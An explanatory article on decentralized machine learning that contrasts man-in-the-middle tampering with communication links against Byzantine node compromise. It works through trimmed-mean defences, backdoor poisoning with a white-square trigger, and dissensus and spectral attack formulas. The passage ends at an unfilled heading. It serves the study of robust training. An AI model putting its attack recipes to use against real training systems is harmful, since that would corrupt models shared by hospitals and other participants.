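# Man-in-the-middle attacks on communication links in decentralized machine learning, and how they differ from Byzantine node compromise

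## How devices train a model without a central server

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many devices, with no central server to coordinate them. Each device keeps its data, maintains its own copy of the model, and exchanges the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) directly with its neighbours in a network until the copies roughly agree. An attacker can take over a device and send arbitrary messages from it, which security researchers call Byzantine node compromise. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker instead alters messages between two devices that are both still following the training procedure correctly. In both cases, the corrupted messages affect the model only when a device mixes the parameters it receives with its own.

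In federated learning, the better-known way to train on scattered data, a server collects the devices' models, averages them and sends the result back. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) surveys training with and without a server. Its example participants include phones and vehicles, which each hold a little data, and hospitals and banks, which hold a lot and cannot share it. Dropping the server removes a single point of failure and a communication bottleneck. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) notes that a server may be impractical for self-driving cars or robot swarms. It uses "distributed" for systems with a server and "decentralized" for systems without one, but other authors treat the words as synonyms or reverse their meanings.

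### Nodes, links and the common goal

A node is a device that holds data, computes, and sends and receives messages. A link is a one-way channel from one node to another. Two devices that exchange models therefore use two links, and an attacker may control only one of them. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025), which studies training over altered links, describes the network this way, as a directed graph, and defines a node's neighbours as all the nodes with a link into it.

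Each node $j$ has a local loss function $L_j(w)$, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $w$ fits that node's own data. Lower is better. With $M$ nodes, the common goal is the set of parameters that makes the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L_j(w)$$

No node can evaluate this average, because that would require every node's data. Instead, each node $j$ keeps its own version of the model, $w_j$, and the problem becomes minimizing the average of the $L_j(w_j)$ subject to all the $w_j$ being equal. The standard algorithm alternates between fitting each $w_j$ to node $j$'s data and bringing the $w_j$ closer together.

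### Decentralized gradient descent

That algorithm is decentralized gradient descent. Larsson and Michelusi (2025), in *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, call it the workhorse of the field, and most of the defences against altered messages are modifications of it. In round $t$, node $j$ computes

$$w_j(t+1) \;=\; \sum_{i} a_{ji}\, w_i(t) \;-\; h\,\nabla L_j\big(w_j(t)\big)$$

The sum runs over node $j$ and its neighbours. The weight node $j$ gives to node $i$'s model is $a_{ji}$, and the weights at each node add up to one. The gradient $\nabla L_j$ is the direction in which the local loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the model toward lower loss. The step size $h$ controls how far the model moves.

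In each round, every node sends its current model over its outgoing links and waits for its neighbours' models. In the averaging step, it replaces its model with a weighted average of that model and the ones it received. In the gradient step, it computes the gradient from its own data and adjusts the model slightly to reduce its own loss. Some algorithms train before exchanging models, but they use the same two steps. Only the averaging step uses the network. The gradient step runs entirely inside the node, so an attacker on a link cannot tamper with it directly. Fang and colleagues rely on this in their algorithm.

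If the weights are also balanced, so that the weights all nodes give to any one node's model add up to one, averaging leaves the mean of all the models unchanged. In a connected network, repeated averaging then brings every node's model to that mean. This takes many rounds in a sparse network, because information travels one link per round. If every node is linked to every other, a single round with equal weights is enough.

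### Five nodes and one altered message

For example, suppose five nodes, A to E, are fully connected, so there are twenty links. Each model is a single number, and the nodes start at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. (Real models have thousands of parameters or many more, but the averaging treats each parameter separately. *Budget-Constrained Multi-Consensus Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Ren, Michelusi and Larsson, 2026) likewise analyzes the one-number case and extends it from there.) Each starting value is the one that best fits that node's own data, so its local gradient is zero and the first round consists only of averaging. With equal weights of one fifth, every node computes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3.

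Now suppose an attacker changes only the message from E to A, so that it reads 1000. Nodes B, C, D and E still compute 3, but A computes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1000) / 5 = 202. In the next round, A follows the protocol and sends 202 to everyone. Leaving the gradient step aside, all five nodes compute (202 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 42.8. One altered message has made the whole network agree on the wrong number. Averaging preserves the mean of the nodes' values, so the error persists.

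The attacker can also move A to any target value $v$ by replacing E's message with $5v - 10$, where 10 is the sum of the four values that the attacker leaves alone. Yang and colleagues describe the same method for a Byzantine node that reports to a server. A simpler attack is to write 1000 into the message from E to A in every round, which makes all five nodes drift towards 1000. Gradient steps would pull each node back towards its own data, but they cannot remove the error while false values keep coming in. More generally, Fang and colleagues argue that decentralized gradient descent cannot screen what it receives and so accumulates falsified data round after round.

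### The trimmed mean

The usual remedy is to replace the plain average with one that ignores extreme values. The trimmed mean discards the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values in a list and averages the rest. *Phocas* (2018) formally defines it for training with a server, where the list contains all $m$ values and the rule averages the remaining $m - 2b$. For a model with many parameters, a device applies the rule to each coordinate separately, so it may keep a neighbour's value in one coordinate and discard it in another.

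Decentralized learning uses a slightly different version. Fang and colleagues trim only the values received from neighbours and always keep the node's own. Here $b$ is the largest number of altered incoming links that any node must withstand in a single round. A node with $n$ neighbours averages its own value with the $n - 2b$ received values that survive trimming, so it divides by $n - 2b + 1$. *BRIDGE* (2019), an earlier work on Byzantine nodes, had already added a trimmed-mean screening step before each update in decentralized gradient descent.

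At node A, with $b = 1$, the received values are 2, 3, 4 and 1000. Node A discards the largest, 1000, and the smallest, 2, then averages 3, 4 and its own 1 to get 8/3, about 2.67. This is much closer to 3 than the plain average of 202, but it is not exact because A discarded an honest value along with the false one. Trimming has to cut both ends because A cannot tell in advance which end a false value will be at.

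Without an attack, A would have received 2, 3, 4 and 5, discarded 2 and 5, and still computed 2.67. The forged 1000 therefore has no effect, and the gap between 2.67 and 3 comes entirely from the defence, whether or not anyone is attacking. A subtler attacker can shift the result a little by replacing E's message with a number below 2. A then discards that number and the 4, and averages 2, 3 and 1 to get 2. Whatever the attacker writes, A's result stays between 2 and 2.67.

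| Node | Start | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, E to A altered | One round later, no further attack | Trimmed mean, E to A altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 202 | 42.8 | 2.67 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 42.8 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 42.8 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 42.8 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 3 | 42.8 | 3.33 |

If the nodes keep trimming and averaging, their values approach 3 even when the attacker writes 1000 every time. A's value rises from 2.67 to 2.89 to 2.96.

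The *Phocas* version, applied to all five values at A, would have dropped 1 and 1000 and returned exactly 3. Its apparent advantage here is mostly luck. Node A would have discarded its own value, the only one of the five that no link attacker could have altered, since it never crossed a link.

Trimming also requires a node to have more than $2b$ neighbours, because otherwise it discards every value it receives. If A had set $b = 2$, it would have discarded all four received values and stayed at 1, which would have blocked the attacker's influence but also everyone else's.

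### Why honest models differ

The five nodes started from different numbers because their data differ. This heterogeneity is normal in practice. Bourgerie and colleagues give examples from hospitals. A hospital in a polluted area records more respiratory disease than one in a clean area, and one hospital may treat mainly young patients while another treats mainly old ones. Two hospitals may even apply different standards for hypertension to the same blood pressure. Each hospital's local loss then has its minimum in a different place, even without tampering.

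Training does not remove the disagreement either. At the parameters that minimize the average loss, the local gradients add up to zero, but each one is generally not zero, as Ren and colleagues note. In the example, let each node's loss be half the squared distance from its starting value, so that A's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. The average loss then has its minimum at 3, and the first round of plain averaging takes every node there. In the second round, with step size 0.1, A's gradient at 3 is 2, so A moves back towards 1, to 2.8, while E moves to 3.2. After that, averaging pulls the nodes together and the gradient steps push them apart, until A settles at about 2.82 and E at about 3.18, even though every node is honest and every message arrives intact.

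The size of this gap depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.05, A would settle at about 2.90. *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Yuan, Ling and Yin, 2013) proves the general result for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. With a fixed step size, the error is guaranteed to shrink until it reaches a level proportional to the step size, but not below that level. A step size that shrinks over time can close the gap, but it slows progress late in training.

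When nodes hold different kinds of data, each incoming message is more valuable, because it carries information that a node cannot get from its own data. Cox, Ioannou and Decouchant (2026), in *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning*, trained image classifiers on 100 nodes and gave each node a very uneven mix of the ten image classes. Average test accuracy was 69.3 per cent when every node received every other node's model, and 61.5 per cent in a fixed network where each node had three neighbours. With seven neighbours, almost all of the difference disappeared. These runs involved no attacker and no trimming, but they suggest how much accuracy a defence may lose if it discards $2b$ messages at every node in every round. A node with seven neighbours and $b = 2$ uses only three of their values in each coordinate.

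Trimming can also directly suppress honest differences between nodes' data. If E's honest starting value is 10 instead of 5, because E's data are unusual, and nobody attacks, the true average is 4. With $b = 1$, each of the other four nodes discards E's 10 as the largest value it received, and keeps discarding E's value in later rounds for as long as it remains the highest. Under repeated trimmed averaging, all five nodes, including E, converge to 3. Trimming has removed most of what E's data had to contribute, because size alone cannot distinguish an honest 10 from an unusual hospital from a 10 that an attacker wrote into the message in transit.

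## Control of a node: the Byzantine model

In the hospital example, the attacker inserted the false 10 into the message in transit. An attacker who controls the hospital's computer can send the same 10 from the source. Researchers call such a computer a Byzantine node. It can depart from the training procedure in any way, such as by sending arbitrary numbers, sending nothing, or following the procedure for a hundred rounds before deviating.

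The model also lets Byzantine nodes collude and gives them full knowledge. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, assume that these nodes act together and know the data, algorithm and models of every honest node. In their model, Byzantine nodes cannot change what an honest node has stored. Nor can they tamper with messages between two honest nodes, which is what a link attacker does. Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, call their attacker "omniscient but not prescient" because it can see every random choice the honest nodes have made so far, including this round's gradients, but not their future choices.

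Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful because a defence that works against the worst attacker also works against weaker ones and against accidents. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) group faulty software and corrupted local data with hacking.

The Byzantine model takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The three had published the underlying work in 1980 as *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. If messages carry no signatures, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors. According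 to Dezhboro and colleagues, control theorists later worked out which networks still allow agreement when each node hears only its neighbours, and machine-learning researchers then built averaging rules for a central server with some Byzantine workers. Adapting those rules to networks without a server is still an active problem.

### What the attacker gains with the node

The attacker gets the node's private data, and can read it or poison it. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested a poisoning attack on 50 nodes that learned to recognize handwritten digits and combined their models by plain averaging. Five Byzantine nodes stamped a small white square on a fifth of their training images and labelled those images as zero. Otherwise they trained normally. When the five nodes were chosen at random, the honest nodes' models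 misread 17 to 41 per cent of stamped test images as zero after 30 rounds, depending on the network. Honest nodes with no Byzantine neighbour picked up the fault too, through their neighbours.

An attacker that also controls a node's computation no longer has to produce its messages by training. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) compares Byzantine failures with data poisoning and finds that Byzantine failures hurt performance on unseen data more. In its numerical example, the Byzantine workers send the most extreme value that the averaging rule will still accept and choose its sign after seeing the first gradient.

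The attacker also holds the node's cryptographic keys, so its false messages carry valid signatures. It has the node's vote, which is the weight that each neighbour gives to the node's model, and it controls all the node's outgoing links at once. In the five-node example, an attacker on the link from E to A could move A to any value, while an attacker who controls E can do that to A, B, C and D in the same round, with a different target for each.

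### The goal shrinks to the honest nodes' loss

The earlier goal was to minimize the average loss over all $M$ nodes. With Byzantine nodes present, researchers replace it by the average over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of honest nodes:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{H}} L_j(w)$$

El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) explain in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* that this is because nobody can guarantee truthful information about a Byzantine node's data. The data never leave the device, so the other nodes see only what the attacker chooses to send. If E is Byzantine in the five-node example, the best attainable answer moves from 3 to 2.5, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Training can't use E's true value of 5, even if the machine still stores it intact. If E is the only hospital that treats children, the model is trained without the children's data.

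Even the smaller goal cannot be met exactly, because nobody can distinguish Byzantine participants from honest ones whose losses are outliers (*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, 2026). Suppose the five nodes, A to E, report 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If E is Byzantine, the right answer is the average of the other four reports, 2.5. If A is Byzantine and E is an honest hospital with unusual data, the right answer is 4.75. The reports are identical in the two cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both and be wrong by at least 1.125 in one of them. The unavoidable error grows with the differences between honest nodes' data and with the share of Byzantine nodes. At a critical share, the breakdown point, the attacker can push the result arbitrarily far.

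### How many nodes, and where

The simplest bound, which *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) calls the f-total model, allows at most $f$ Byzantine nodes in the whole network. The f-local model instead allows at most $f$ Byzantine nodes among the neighbours of any honest node, so the network as a whole can contain far more than $f$. For example, a network could consist of a hundred groups of ten tightly linked nodes, with one Byzantine node in each group and links between groups joining only honest nodes. It would contain a hundred Byzantine nodes, but no honest node would have more than one Byzantine neighbour.

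He et al. go further and replace the count of Byzantine nodes with the largest total averaging weight that any honest node in the network gives to its Byzantine neighbours. One Byzantine node with heavily weighted links to every other node can do more harm than many Byzantine nodes to which honest nodes give little weight.

The position of the Byzantine nodes in the network also affects how much damage they do. Gabrielli and Tolomei score a set of nodes by the weight with which its messages reach honest nodes over all of training, directly or through relays, and then search for the set of five with the highest score. In a network with a dense core and a sparse edge, the white-square attack succeeded on 17 per cent of images with five randomly chosen nodes and on about 61 per cent with nodes chosen by score. A cruder attack, which added a large fixed error to each message, lowered the honest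 nodes' accuracy by 13 points with random nodes and 21 with chosen ones. These figures are for plain averaging, but Gabrielli and Tolomei report that well-chosen positions keep their advantage against robust rules. Many published tests place the Byzantine nodes at random or by hand, so they may overstate how well a defence works.

If nodes choose new neighbours at random every round, the number of Byzantine neighbours each node has varies by chance. El Mrini and colleagues let each honest node fetch models from $s$ randomly chosen nodes per round. With 100 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, and $s = 15$, they have to plan for some node, in some round, averaging as many as 7 Byzantine models among 16 (its own and the 15 it fetches). That is 44 per cent, although only 10 per cent of all nodes are Byzantine. At the same Byzantine share, the number of neighbours that suffices for safety grows only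 with the logarithm of the network's size. In their simulation of 100,000 nodes with 10 per cent Byzantine, 30 random neighbours per node were enough to keep an honest majority around every honest node for 200 rounds. They simulated only the sampling, because training 100,000 models would have taken too much computation.

The same effect appears in federated learning when few devices take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) sets the overall Byzantine share at a nominally safe 15 per cent and the participation rate at 2 per cent. It finds that in more than 21 per cent of rounds, the participants include more Byzantine devices than the averaging rule can tolerate.

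### Attackers that move

Most of this work assumes a static attack, in which the same nodes stay Byzantine throughout. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) study workers that report to a server and switch between honest and Byzantine behavior. An attacker might switch workers to escape detection, or a software update might cause the switch unintentionally.

Switching which workers are Byzantine matters because good defences rely on memory of past rounds. Honest gradients are noisy, since each worker computes them from a small random sample of data, and a Byzantine worker can hide a small, consistent bias inside that noise. The bias is hard to distinguish from noise in any single round, but over many rounds the honest noise averages out, leaving the bias detectable. Earlier work proved that a method with no memory of past rounds may fail to converge, even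 against a static attack. Once identities switch, however, memory becomes unreliable, because the running average of a worker that has returned to honesty still includes the false gradients it sent earlier.

Dorfman and colleagues resolve this by keeping the memory short. In each round, the method draws a random batch size for the honest workers' gradients. Most batches are small and a few are very large, and the server combines the results so that the large batches correct the bias of the small ones. The expected computation per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. The method converges nearly as fast as the best static methods if the identities of the Byzantine workers change in no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, or roughly 100 changes in a run of 10,000 rounds. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of changes. If the identities change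 in every round, an earlier impossibility result rules out convergence.

*Bant* (2025) allows a new set of Byzantine workers at every step and needs only one honest worker at a time. It avoids the impossibility result through an additional assumption that the server holds a small trial dataset, which it uses to score each update. Decentralized learning has no server to hold such a dataset. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* handles moving attackers without a server, but for the simpler task of agreeing on a number within the range of the honest nodes' starting values.

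### Equivocation

A Byzantine node equivocates when it sends different versions of the same message to different neighbours. Control theorists often reserve "Byzantine" for nodes that can do this, and call a node "malicious" if it can send false messages but must send the same one to every neighbour.

Honest nodes can force this restriction on an attacker if they can all talk to one another. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) uses the classical method, in which a node accepts a message only after a quorum of $M - f$ nodes has confirmed the same version. It cannot wait for more confirmations because the $f$ Byzantine nodes may stay silent. Any two quorums share at least $M - 2f$ nodes. If fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine, they share at least $f + 1$, so at least one shared node is honest. An honest node confirms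 only one version, so two conflicting versions cannot both be accepted. With three nodes, one of them Byzantine, two quorums of two may share only the Byzantine node, and the method fails. He and colleagues point out that such protocols are not available in a sparse network, where a node hears only its neighbours.

Their dissensus attack shows what equivocation makes possible. The attacker wants the honest nodes to disagree, so it works out how far each honest node's honest neighbours would pull it, and sends that node a message that pulls the other way. In the notation used earlier, a Byzantine neighbour sends honest node $j$ the value

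$$\tilde{w}_j \;=\; w_j \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}_j} a_{ji}\,(w_i - w_j)}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}_j} a_{ji}}$$

where $\mathcal{H}_j$ and $\mathcal{B}_j$ are node $j$'s honest and Byzantine neighbours. The numerator is the honest pull on node $j$. Dividing by the Byzantine weight makes the counter-pull the right size once node $j$ has averaged the message in. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the two pulls cancel and the node does not move. With a larger $\varepsilon$ it moves away from its honest neighbours.

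Suppose E is Byzantine, the honest nodes A to D hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each value has weight one fifth. The values of A's honest neighbours exceed A's by 1, 2 and 3, so E sends A the value 1 − 6 = −5, and A computes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 − 5) / 5 = 1.

| Honest node | Start | Message from E, ε = 1 | New value | Message from E, ε = 2 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −5 | 1 | −11 | −0.2 |
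| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3.4 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 5.2 |

At $\varepsilon = 2$ the gap between A and D grows from 3 to 5.4 in one round, and by the same factor of 1.8 in every later round. The honest average stays at 2.5, so a check on the average would not detect the attack. The gap grows only because E equivocates, sending different numbers to different nodes. If E had to send all four nodes the same number, however extreme, they would all compute the same average and agree at once, though on a wrong value.

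Trimming discards messages this crude. With $b = 1$, the trimmed mean takes the four honest nodes to 2, 2, 3 and 3 in either case. A serious attacker therefore scales each message to get past the defence, and Gaucher and colleagues tune the scale separately for every honest node. When He and colleagues tried the dissensus attack on their own defence, which limits how far any one neighbour can move a node, they used two dense groups joined by a single link. Accuracy fell markedly as the Byzantine weight rose. With many attackers, the average of all the honest models did worse than the average within either group, because the groups had in effect trained two different models.

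Gaucher and colleagues regard the dissensus attack as short-sighted, because it maximizes disagreement only in the next round. Over many rounds, disagreement within a tightly linked group fades quickly, while disagreement between two loosely linked groups lasts. Their spectral attack aims at the kind that lasts. It gives each honest node $j$ a number $e_j$ from the Fiedler vector, a standard tool for finding the weakest cut through a network. Nodes on one side of the cut typically get positive numbers and nodes on the other side negative ones. The attacker then sends node $j$ the value

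$$\tilde{w}_j \;=\; w_j + \zeta_j\, e_j \sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} e_i\, w_i$$

where $\zeta_j$ is the tuned scale. The sum measures how far the two sides already disagree, and the message pushes each node further towards its own side. The authors tested it on digit recognition with 26 honest nodes in two groups of 13, where each node had eight links to the other group. It did more damage than the dissensus attack to three of the four defences they tried, and their own defence held up well. They ran each training experiment once, so small differences between the defences mean little.

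### How many Byzantine nodes a sparse network can bear

In a fully connected network, the one-third limit still applies. For sparse networks, Gaucher and colleagues state the limit in terms of $\beta$, the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours at any honest node, and $\mu$, the algebraic connectivity of the network that remains when the Byzantine nodes are removed. $\mu$ is zero if that remaining network is disconnected, and it rises as more links cross the network's weakest cut.

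They prove that if $\mu \le 2\beta$, no algorithm can guarantee even that one exchange of messages brings the honest nodes closer, on average, to their true mean. The proof uses three groups of equal size, with each node having the same number of links to each of the other two groups. One group is Byzantine, and the honest nodes do not know which. Suppose the first group holds the value $x$ and receives $x$ from the second group and $y$ from the third. If the third group is Byzantine, the honest nodes already agree, and a sound algorithm must not change their values. The first group cannot rule this case out, so it must stay at $x$. Now suppose the first two groups are honest and hold $x$ and $y$, and the third sends each of them its own value back. By the same reasoning, neither honest group ever changes its value. This last step needs equivocation, which means sending different values to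 different nodes. If the third group had to send everyone the same value, at least one honest group would not receive its own value back, and the argument would not force that group to keep its value.

A practical rule from the same work succeeds whenever $4\beta < \mu$. If every link has weight one and the network is fully connected, $\mu$ is the number of honest nodes and $\beta$ the number of Byzantine ones. The impossibility result then gives the familiar limit of one third Byzantine nodes, and the practical rule tolerates just under one fifth. For an earlier rule, from 2023, the guaranteed fraction shrank as the network grew, to about one node in ninety with 100 honest nodes. Sparser networks have lower limits. In the network of two groups of 13, $\mu$ is 16, so the limit is seven Byzantine neighbours per honest node, and the practical rule is guaranteed to tolerate only three. If the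 same 26 nodes were fully connected, the limit would in principle be twelve.

The impossibility result applies to the class of networks with $\mu \le 2\beta$ as a whole, so particular networks in it may still be safe, and a condition based on some other property of the network could show this. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which deals with groups of language-model agents, uses one such property, r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two disjoint groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with at least $r$ neighbours outside its own group. Removing up to $k$ incoming links at every node lowers $r$ by at most $k$. A $(2f+1)$-robust network therefore stays at least 1-robust after each node discards $2f$ messages, as trimming requires, so no two groups can both lose all contact with the outside. Tolerating more Byzantine nodes requires a denser network.

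A single badly placed Byzantine node can be enough to cause large errors. He et al. consider two large groups of nodes, joined to each other by one link and both linked to one Byzantine node. Every node in the first group holds 0. In one scenario, the second group also holds 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to be the gateway to a third group that holds 1. In the other, the second group holds 1 and the imaginary third group holds 0. The first group receives the same information in both scenarios, but the true averages are 0 and 0.5. Any algorithm must therefore be badly wrong in one of them, although the Byzantine node controls only two links. He et al. recommend adding random links to such networks.

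Sparse networks also slow training. Li, Cao and Song, in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*, measure sparsity by the spectral gap, which falls towards zero as information takes longer to spread. With earlier Byzantine-resilient methods, the length of the initial slow phase of training grew with the sixth power of one over the gap. Their method reduces this to the second power when the share of Byzantine nodes is small, so at a gap of 0.1 the factor falls from a million to a hundred.

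In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026), each node instead uses statistical tests to identify its Byzantine neighbours and cuts them off. The main requirement is then that the honest nodes remain connected. Connection alone is not enough, because the honest nodes in the two-group example are connected and still cannot reach agreement. The method also needs a bound on how far any honest node's gradient can differ from the honest average. Without one, a node cannot distinguish a Byzantine neighbour from an honest neighbour with unusual data.

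## Control of a link: the man-in-the-middle model

Cutting off a neighbour is no remedy if the neighbour is honest and someone is changing its messages on the way. In a link attack every node is honest. In *RESIST*, Fang and colleagues write the message that node $j$ receives from its neighbour $u$ in round $t$ as

$$m'_{uj}(t) \;=\; m_{uj}(t) + \zeta_{uj}(t)$$

Here $m_{uj}(t)$ is the message that $u$ sent and $\zeta_{uj}(t)$ is the attacker's change. The change can take any value and may or may not depend on the true message, so the sum can represent any message the attacker wants to deliver. To deliver 1000 when E has sent 5, the attacker sets $\zeta = 995$.

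What the model does restrict is the number of altered links. Let $\mathcal{N}_j^b(t)$ be the set of neighbours whose messages to node $j$ the attacker alters in round $t$. The attacker's strength is the size of the largest such set, over all nodes and all rounds:

$$b \;=\; \sup_t \, \sup_j \, \big|\mathcal{N}_j^b(t)\big|$$

The nodes do not know which links are under attack. Each node needs only a value for $b$ to use in its averaging rule. If the nodes guess too low, the guarantees no longer hold.

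### An attack that changes links

Fang and colleagues illustrate the model with $b = 1$ and a node $j$ that has neighbours $u$ and $v$. At one moment the attacker alters the message from $u$ to $j$ and leaves the one from $v$ alone. Later it releases the link from $u$ and alters the message from $v$ instead. It can switch links at any time and as often as it likes. It can do the same at every other node at the same time, because $b$ limits the number of altered links at each receiver separately.

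In the five-node network, suppose all nodes use the trimmed mean with $b = 1$ and the attacker first writes 1000 into the message from E to A, as before. Node A computes 2.67. In the next round the attacker leaves E's message alone and writes 1000 into D's. Node A then receives 3, 3, 1000 and 3.33, discards the 1000 and one of the 3s, and averages the rest with its own 2.67 to get exactly 3. If the attacker had stayed on the link from E, node A would have reached only 2.89, so moving weakened the attack slightly.

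One version of the RESIST paper describes the moving attack as "significantly more potent". Another explicitly avoids claiming that moving attacks do more damage than the worst static one. The second version is better, since a moving attacker can always stay put and match a static one, but it isn't guaranteed to gain by moving.

The better reason to let the attacker move between links is that a static model overcounts altered links. Over four rounds, an attacker with $b = 1$ could alter each of A's four incoming links in turn. A static model would have to count all four as altered in every round, so $b$ would be 4 and trimming would need more than eight neighbours. Counting altered links separately in each round keeps $b$ at 1, and A's four neighbours are enough.

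Whether link faults can move does matter when the nodes must agree exactly. In *Impossibility Results and Lower Bounds for Consensus Under Link Failures*, Schmid, Weiss and Keidar consider two nodes that must agree on a yes-or-no value while the network may lose messages in one direction, but not both, in each round. No deterministic algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if that direction can change between rounds, but solutions exist if it is fixed. Decentralized learning needs only approximate agreement, so this result does not transfer directly.

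### Ways of limiting the attacker

The attacker must be limited in some way, because one who rewrites everything that A receives can make A see any network the attacker chooses. Even deleting messages is enough to prevent agreement if the attacker can delete any number of them. Schmid and colleagues retell a proof of this that goes back to a 1978 paper by Gray on databases. It shows that no protocol can guarantee that two nodes always choose the same value, if they must choose 0 when both start with 0, and 1 when both start with 1 and no message is lost.

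Suppose an algorithm always makes two nodes choose the same value, and choose their starting value if they share one, even when messages are deleted. If both start with 1 and every message arrives, both choose 1. If the last message is deleted, its sender cannot tell and still chooses 1, so the receiver must too. Repeating this step until no messages remain shows that both nodes choose 1 without hearing from each other. If one node's starting value is then changed to 0, the other cannot tell and still chooses 1, so both do. By the same reasoning, both still choose 1 when the other starting value is also changed to 0. This contradicts the assumption, because both nodes started with 0 and should have chosen it.

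The oldest kind of limit caps the number of faulty links in the whole network. Nicola Santoro and Peter Widmayer proposed it for networks whose nodes all work correctly. Their version lets the set of faulty links change each round. *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures* (Tseng and Vaidya, 2014) applies the limit to directed networks. At most $k$ links may misbehave in a round, and the attacker chooses which ones. With $k = 4$, it can alter everything A receives or everything E sends. Four faulty links are enough to prevent any deterministic algorithm from guaranteeing exact agreement among the five nodes. Santoro and Widmayer proved that this guarantee is impossible if in each round one node, not always the same one, may lose all its outgoing messages.

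RESIST limits the attacker to $b$ altered incoming links per receiver, so with $M$ nodes the attacker can alter up to $Mb$ links per round. For $b = 1$, that is 5 of the 20 links in the five-node example and 100 of the 9,900 links among 100 fully connected nodes. RESIST sets no separate limit on outgoing links. With $b = 1$, the attacker can alter all four of E's outgoing messages, because each goes to a different receiver, and can also alter one message sent to E.

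Schmid and colleagues close this gap by separately limiting the number of faulty incoming and outgoing links at each node. If both limits are one, the attacker can still alter messages on five links, but no two of those links can share a sender or a receiver. For instance, it could alter A's message to B, B's to C, C's to D, D's to E and E's to A. They count 25 links in a network of this size because they include a link from each node to itself, but at most five can be faulty. Within each limit, they set a lower limit for messages that arrive false rather than never arriving.

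Schmid and colleagues count link failures per node because a fixed limit on the total becomes unrealistic as networks grow. If each of the 9,900 links among 100 nodes fails independently one time in a hundred, about 99 links fail in every round, but only about one at each receiver. A limit of ten per node would almost never be exceeded. They compare several models of link failure in such a setting, and theirs is the only one whose assumptions hold with probability approaching one as the network grows. This is a good argument for the per-node limit when failures are accidental, but a much weaker one when they are caused by an attacker, who has no reason to spread its efforts evenly.

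Liu, Tang and Mei (2025), in *Zeroth-order Algorithms for Distributed Online Optimization against Byzantine Edge Attacks*, divide the links in each round into trusted, normal and adversarial ones, and let the attacker control any number of links outside the trusted set. Each node knows which of its incoming links are trusted, but it cannot tell a normal link from an adversarial one. Instead of limiting the number of adversarial links, the paper requires that the trusted links over some fixed number of consecutive rounds together form a network in which every node can reach every other.

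In the five-node network, a one-way ring of five trusted links satisfies this requirement, which leaves 15 links open to attack in every round. If the five ring links take turns, one per round, the attacker may alter 19 links in each round. If the fixed number of rounds is longer still, some rounds can have no trusted links, leaving all 20 open. The trusted links still have to be built, and Liu and colleagues suggest physically isolated, access-controlled ones. They also assume that each trusted link has a protected return channel, which carries a single number per round.

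The table gives the maximum number of links the attacker can alter in one round of the five-node network, and whether the attacker can take over all of one node's incoming or outgoing messages.

| Limit on the attacker | Altered links, out of 20 | Everything A receives? | Everything E sends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ in the whole network | 1 | No | No |
| $k = 4$ in the whole network | 4 | Yes | Yes |
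| $b = 1$ at each receiver | 5 | No | Yes |
| One incoming and one outgoing link at each node | 5 | No | No |
| Any link outside a trusted ring | 15 | No | No |

A defence that withstands $b$ altered links at every receiver also withstands any attack on $b$ links in total, since no receiver can then have more than $b$ altered links. A defence that withstands $b$ altered links in total does not necessarily withstand $b$ at every receiver.

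All these limits restrict the number of links the attacker can control, but not how far it may change a message. Liu and colleagues mention a weaker family of models that bound the size of the false data. If the attacker could change E's message to A by at most 1, it could move A's plain average by at most 0.2.

### How an attacker reaches a link

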